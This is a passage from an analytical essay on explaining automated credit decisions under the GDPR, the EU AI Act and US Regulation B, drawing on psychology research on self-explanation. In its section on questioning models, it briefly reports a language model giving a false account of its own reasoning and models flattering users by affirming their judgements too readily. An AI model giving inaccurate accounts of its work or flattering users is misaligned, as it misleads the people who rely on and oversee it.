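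A complete list of a network's arithmetic would be faithful but too hard to understand to meet this standard. A clear, sensible reason written by a reviewer would also fail if the system didn't apply it. If the real assessment of CK differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet had described to her, the company had to explain the difference.

Under the judgment, the Austrian court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company can work this out for an unreadable network by running it again with different data, as with other counterfactual explanations. So the missing rules and records in steps 1 and 2 of the argument don't necessarily prevent a company from meeting its legal duty.

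CK would still find it hard to check what the company told her. The Austrian court worried that companies could give false information, and the expert's list of scores was meant to prevent that. Such a list contains other people's data, and the formula may be a trade secret. The CJEU therefore requires companies to give disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. A regulator that sees many cases is much more likely to find out whether an explanation is true than a customer who sees only her own.

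### The AI Act and its moving dates

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, developers of "high-risk" systems must enable the people who oversee them to understand what a system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, and stay aware of automation bias (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 14*, the European Commission's online copy). Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly, reject or reverse it, and stop the system (activeMind.legal).

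Under these rules, the overseer is meant to recognise a wrong output and prevent it from doing harm, but doesn't have to explain why the network produced it. The paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on developers doesn't adequately address design and working context as causes of automation bias. For example, a developer can warn a bank's reviewers about over-reliance, but the bank decides how many files each reviewer must clear in an hour.

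Lenders don't have to comply with Article 14 yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit assessment (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). For AI in certain regulated products, the regulation postponed it from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Annex III's entry on credit assessment excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so it would not cover the bank's fraud check.

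The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* entitles a person affected by a decision to "clear and meaningful explanations", from the organisation that used the AI system, of the system's role and the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on an AI output, so it can apply even when a person really made the decision. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

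It is doubtful whether an applicant refused a loan in December 2026 can use Article 86. The amending regulation didn't postpone the article, so it began to apply on 2 August 2026, the general starting date given in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. But the right applies only if the system is high-risk, and the rules for classifying systems that way don't apply until December 2027. Another provision, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, exempts most systems already on the market by then unless their design later changes significantly. A lender could rely on either point to refuse an explanation.

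### Specific reasons in American credit law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give refused applicants the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. A lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low.

The official commentary on Regulation B puts disclosing how a decision was made ahead of justifying it. CDIA, a trade association for companies that handle consumer data, quotes the commentary's requirement that lenders disclose "the actual reasons for denial" even if applicants can't see what a factor has to do with creditworthiness. The commentary gives the age of the applicant's car as an example. Lenders also don't have to explain how a factor counted against an applicant, so a letter can just list "length of residence".

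The commentary also allows more than one method for picking the principal reasons from a credit score. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for those who only just passed. The two baselines can produce different reasons for the same refusal, as different baselines do with Shapley values, and either set of reasons would be legal.

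The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, applied this duty to complex models in two circulars. When it issued *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), on credit decisions based on complex algorithms, the CFPB announced that lenders who used such algorithms still had to give specific reasons. *Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders could use the reasons on the CFPB's sample forms only if these were specific and were the principal reasons for the refusal.

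The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The withdrawal didn't change the Act or Regulation B, so a lender that uses a neural network still owes applicants specific reasons, but it can no longer rely on the circulars for how to produce those reasons. New guidance may be slow to come, since Cooley's *CFPB and DOJ Withdraw 2023 Statement on ECOA and Noncitizen Borrowers* describes a CFPB policy of issuing guidance only when it is necessary and would reduce the burden on companies.

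### One refusal and two reasons

Suppose an applicant earns 2,400 a month, pays 600 a month on existing loans, and moved to a new address four months ago. The lender's network gives the application a score of 0.46, and the pass mark is 0.50. A reviewer looks at the file, confirms the refusal and writes "existing repayments too high". The lender then runs the network again with one fact changed at a time:

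| Change | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.46 | refuse |
| no existing repayments | 0.48 | refuse |
| three years at the current address | 0.58 | approve |

The reviewer's reason is a reasonable justification, since a quarter of the applicant's income already goes to loan payments. But the network would have refused the application even without those loans. If the reviewer confirms nearly every refusal, the stated reason doesn't describe what the lender did. An applicant who believed the reason might spend a year paying off the loans and then be refused again after another move.

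Under the GDPR, the lender would have to explain the principles it actually applied, and telling the applicant what the result would have been with three years at the same address would be a good start. Under Regulation B, the letter should give length of residence as a reason, and the lender can't cite repayments instead just because they sound more sensible.

The answer changes if the reviewer has real power. Suppose the lender sends every score between 0.40 and 0.60 to a loan officer, who reads the whole file and approves about half of these applications. If the officer refuses this application because of the repayments, "existing repayments too high" is a process explanation of the lender's decision, though still not of the network's score. Under the commentary on Regulation B, when a score falls in a grey area and a person then refuses the application, the reasons must come from both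 the score and the person's assessment.

Step 4 of the argument, that the reviewer's reasons are the reviewer's own, is therefore a problem only if the reviewer didn't really decide. Under Article 86, the lender would explain that the score had sent the file to an officer and that the officer had refused it because of the repayments. Under the GDPR, the officer's involvement could entitle the applicant to less explanation. If the score no longer determines the result, the decision probably isn't solely automated, and the special right to an explanation in Article 15 may not apply.

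All this assumes that the loan officer knows why they refused the application.

### Whether people know their own reasons

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson challenged that assumption in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers picked the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it.

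Another study came closer to a loan officer's work. Participants read a job application and rated the applicant's qualities. The researchers varied details between copies, such as whether the applicant had been in a car accident or had spilled coffee during an interview. For most ratings, the details participants said had influenced them bore little relation to the ones that had. Their answers closely matched the guesses of people who had not read the application and were asked what would influence them. Both groups were accurate only for ratings of intelligence.

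Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain their own judgements often don't observe how they reached them, and rely instead on general ideas about plausible causes. A reviewer who writes "possible stolen card" next to a network's flag is likewise giving a plausible cause without having observed how the network produced the flag.

Later researchers narrowed this claim. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that each participant had seen only one version of the materials, so they couldn't have known how a different version would have changed their answers. Ben Newell and David Shanks pointed out in 2014 that the shoppers had probably examined the stockings from left to right and tended to prefer the latest pair. Position would then have affected their choice only through the order of inspection, and a shopper who denied choosing by position could have been right about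 the immediate reason. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report their thoughts much more accurately when they think aloud during a task than when someone later asks why they did it.

People sometimes invent reasons for their choices. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked participants to choose the more attractive of two faces in photographs. The researchers secretly swapped some of the photographs before asking participants to explain their choice. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. In many of the other cases, they gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected, sometimes citing features that only that face had.

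Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated this experiment in 2013, but for some choices an interviewer first helped participants recall in detail how they had decided. With this help, participants detected 80% of the swaps. So people may know more about their decisions than they say when asked a quick question, though few lenders would pay for such an interview.

Together, these studies suggest that a loan officer can often report correctly that they calculated the ratio of repayments to income and found it high. They are much less likely to know whether the applicant's accent or a long queue of files made the same ratio look worse.

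### Is it a double standard?

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), by John Zerilli, Alistair Knott and colleagues, argues that critics demand more of AI than of people. We accept a judge's explanation in terms of what they believed and were trying to achieve, without expecting them to describe the activity of their brain cells, although they may have hidden biases. The paper argues that explanations of AI should aim for the same level.

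This is a good objection to anyone who rejects every explanation short of a complete trace, but it doesn't justify accepting any sensible reason, because we still expect a judge's stated reasons to be roughly the real ones. The standard in *Dun & Bradstreet* is quite similar, since it requires a short, true account in ordinary language. Regulation B likewise requires the stated reasons to relate to factors that the person actually reviewed or the scoring system actually scored. The GDPR does have a double standard, because its right to meaningful information about the logic applies to automated decisions but not to an employee's own judgement.

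Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defended a double standard in a 2022 reply to Zerilli and colleagues. We can explain people through their beliefs and goals partly because other people think in similar ways. An algorithm may not work that way, so explaining it may also require knowing how its developers designed and trained it. For example, no ordinary medical reason would have revealed that the cancer classifier was relying on the scanner's image resolution.

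Alex John London, a philosopher who works on medical ethics, argued in 2019 that medicine has never required explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and the mechanism of lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder, is still uncertain. Trials had shown that these drugs worked. London argues that hospitals should likewise care more about whether an AI system has proved accurate and reliable for a particular use than about whether anyone can explain it.

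That argument is strong for diagnosis, where patient and hospital both want the right answer, although high average accuracy doesn't show whether a particular answer is right. It is weaker for loans, because a model can predict repayment accurately by using information that the lender has no right to use. A refused applicant may want to challenge the rule as well as the prediction, and to do that they need to know something about the rule.

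### Questioning a person and questioning a model

Another common defence of human decision-makers is that even if people often don't know their own reasons, others can question them, hold them to what they said and make them answer for it. A language model can also reply to questions, so some of this may apply to it too.

A loan officer questioned about a refusal might remember a detail, admit a mistake or phone the applicant. A language model can discuss a refusal at length, but its account of its own process may be false. Claude, for example, said it had carried a 1 when doing arithmetic, but it hadn't. The officer's account may be false for similar reasons. A great advantage of the model is that the lender can give a fresh copy the same file with only the address changed, which is impossible with an officer who remembers the first file.

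A model may also give in too easily when someone challenges it. *Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did. If a model reverses a refusal after an applicant complains, the lender needs to check whether the applicant supplied a good argument or merely persisted.

Stated reasons also affect later cases. Suppose a loan officer tells an applicant they were refused because repayments would take up 25% of their income. If the officer then approves someone with the same ratio, colleagues can object, and the officer must change the decision or point to a relevant difference. This can make a reason useful even if the officer invented it. The ratio may not have caused the first refusal, but it will cause later ones if the officer sticks to the rule.

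A language model doesn't normally work this way, because giving one applicant a reason doesn't change its weights, and the next application usually starts a new conversation. The lender could add the 25% rule to the model's instructions and then test the model on hundreds of old files, which would be a more thorough check than any officer faces. But the lender would have to do this deliberately and repeat it whenever it changed the model.

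Answering for a decision is the hardest part to transfer to a model. An officer can lose a job, face a lawsuit or apologise, and fear of these consequences may make them more careful. A model has no job or money to lose, so the law makes people and organisations answerable instead. The GDPR, for example, places the duty to explain on the company responsible for the decision.

A reviewer who signs a refusal takes on some of that responsibility, but doesn't necessarily gain any control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they could barely influence. The reviewer who wrote "existing repayments too high" could fairly be held responsible for that sentence. To be responsible for the refusal as well, they would have needed the authority to approve the loan and some way of finding out that the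 address had caused the refusal.
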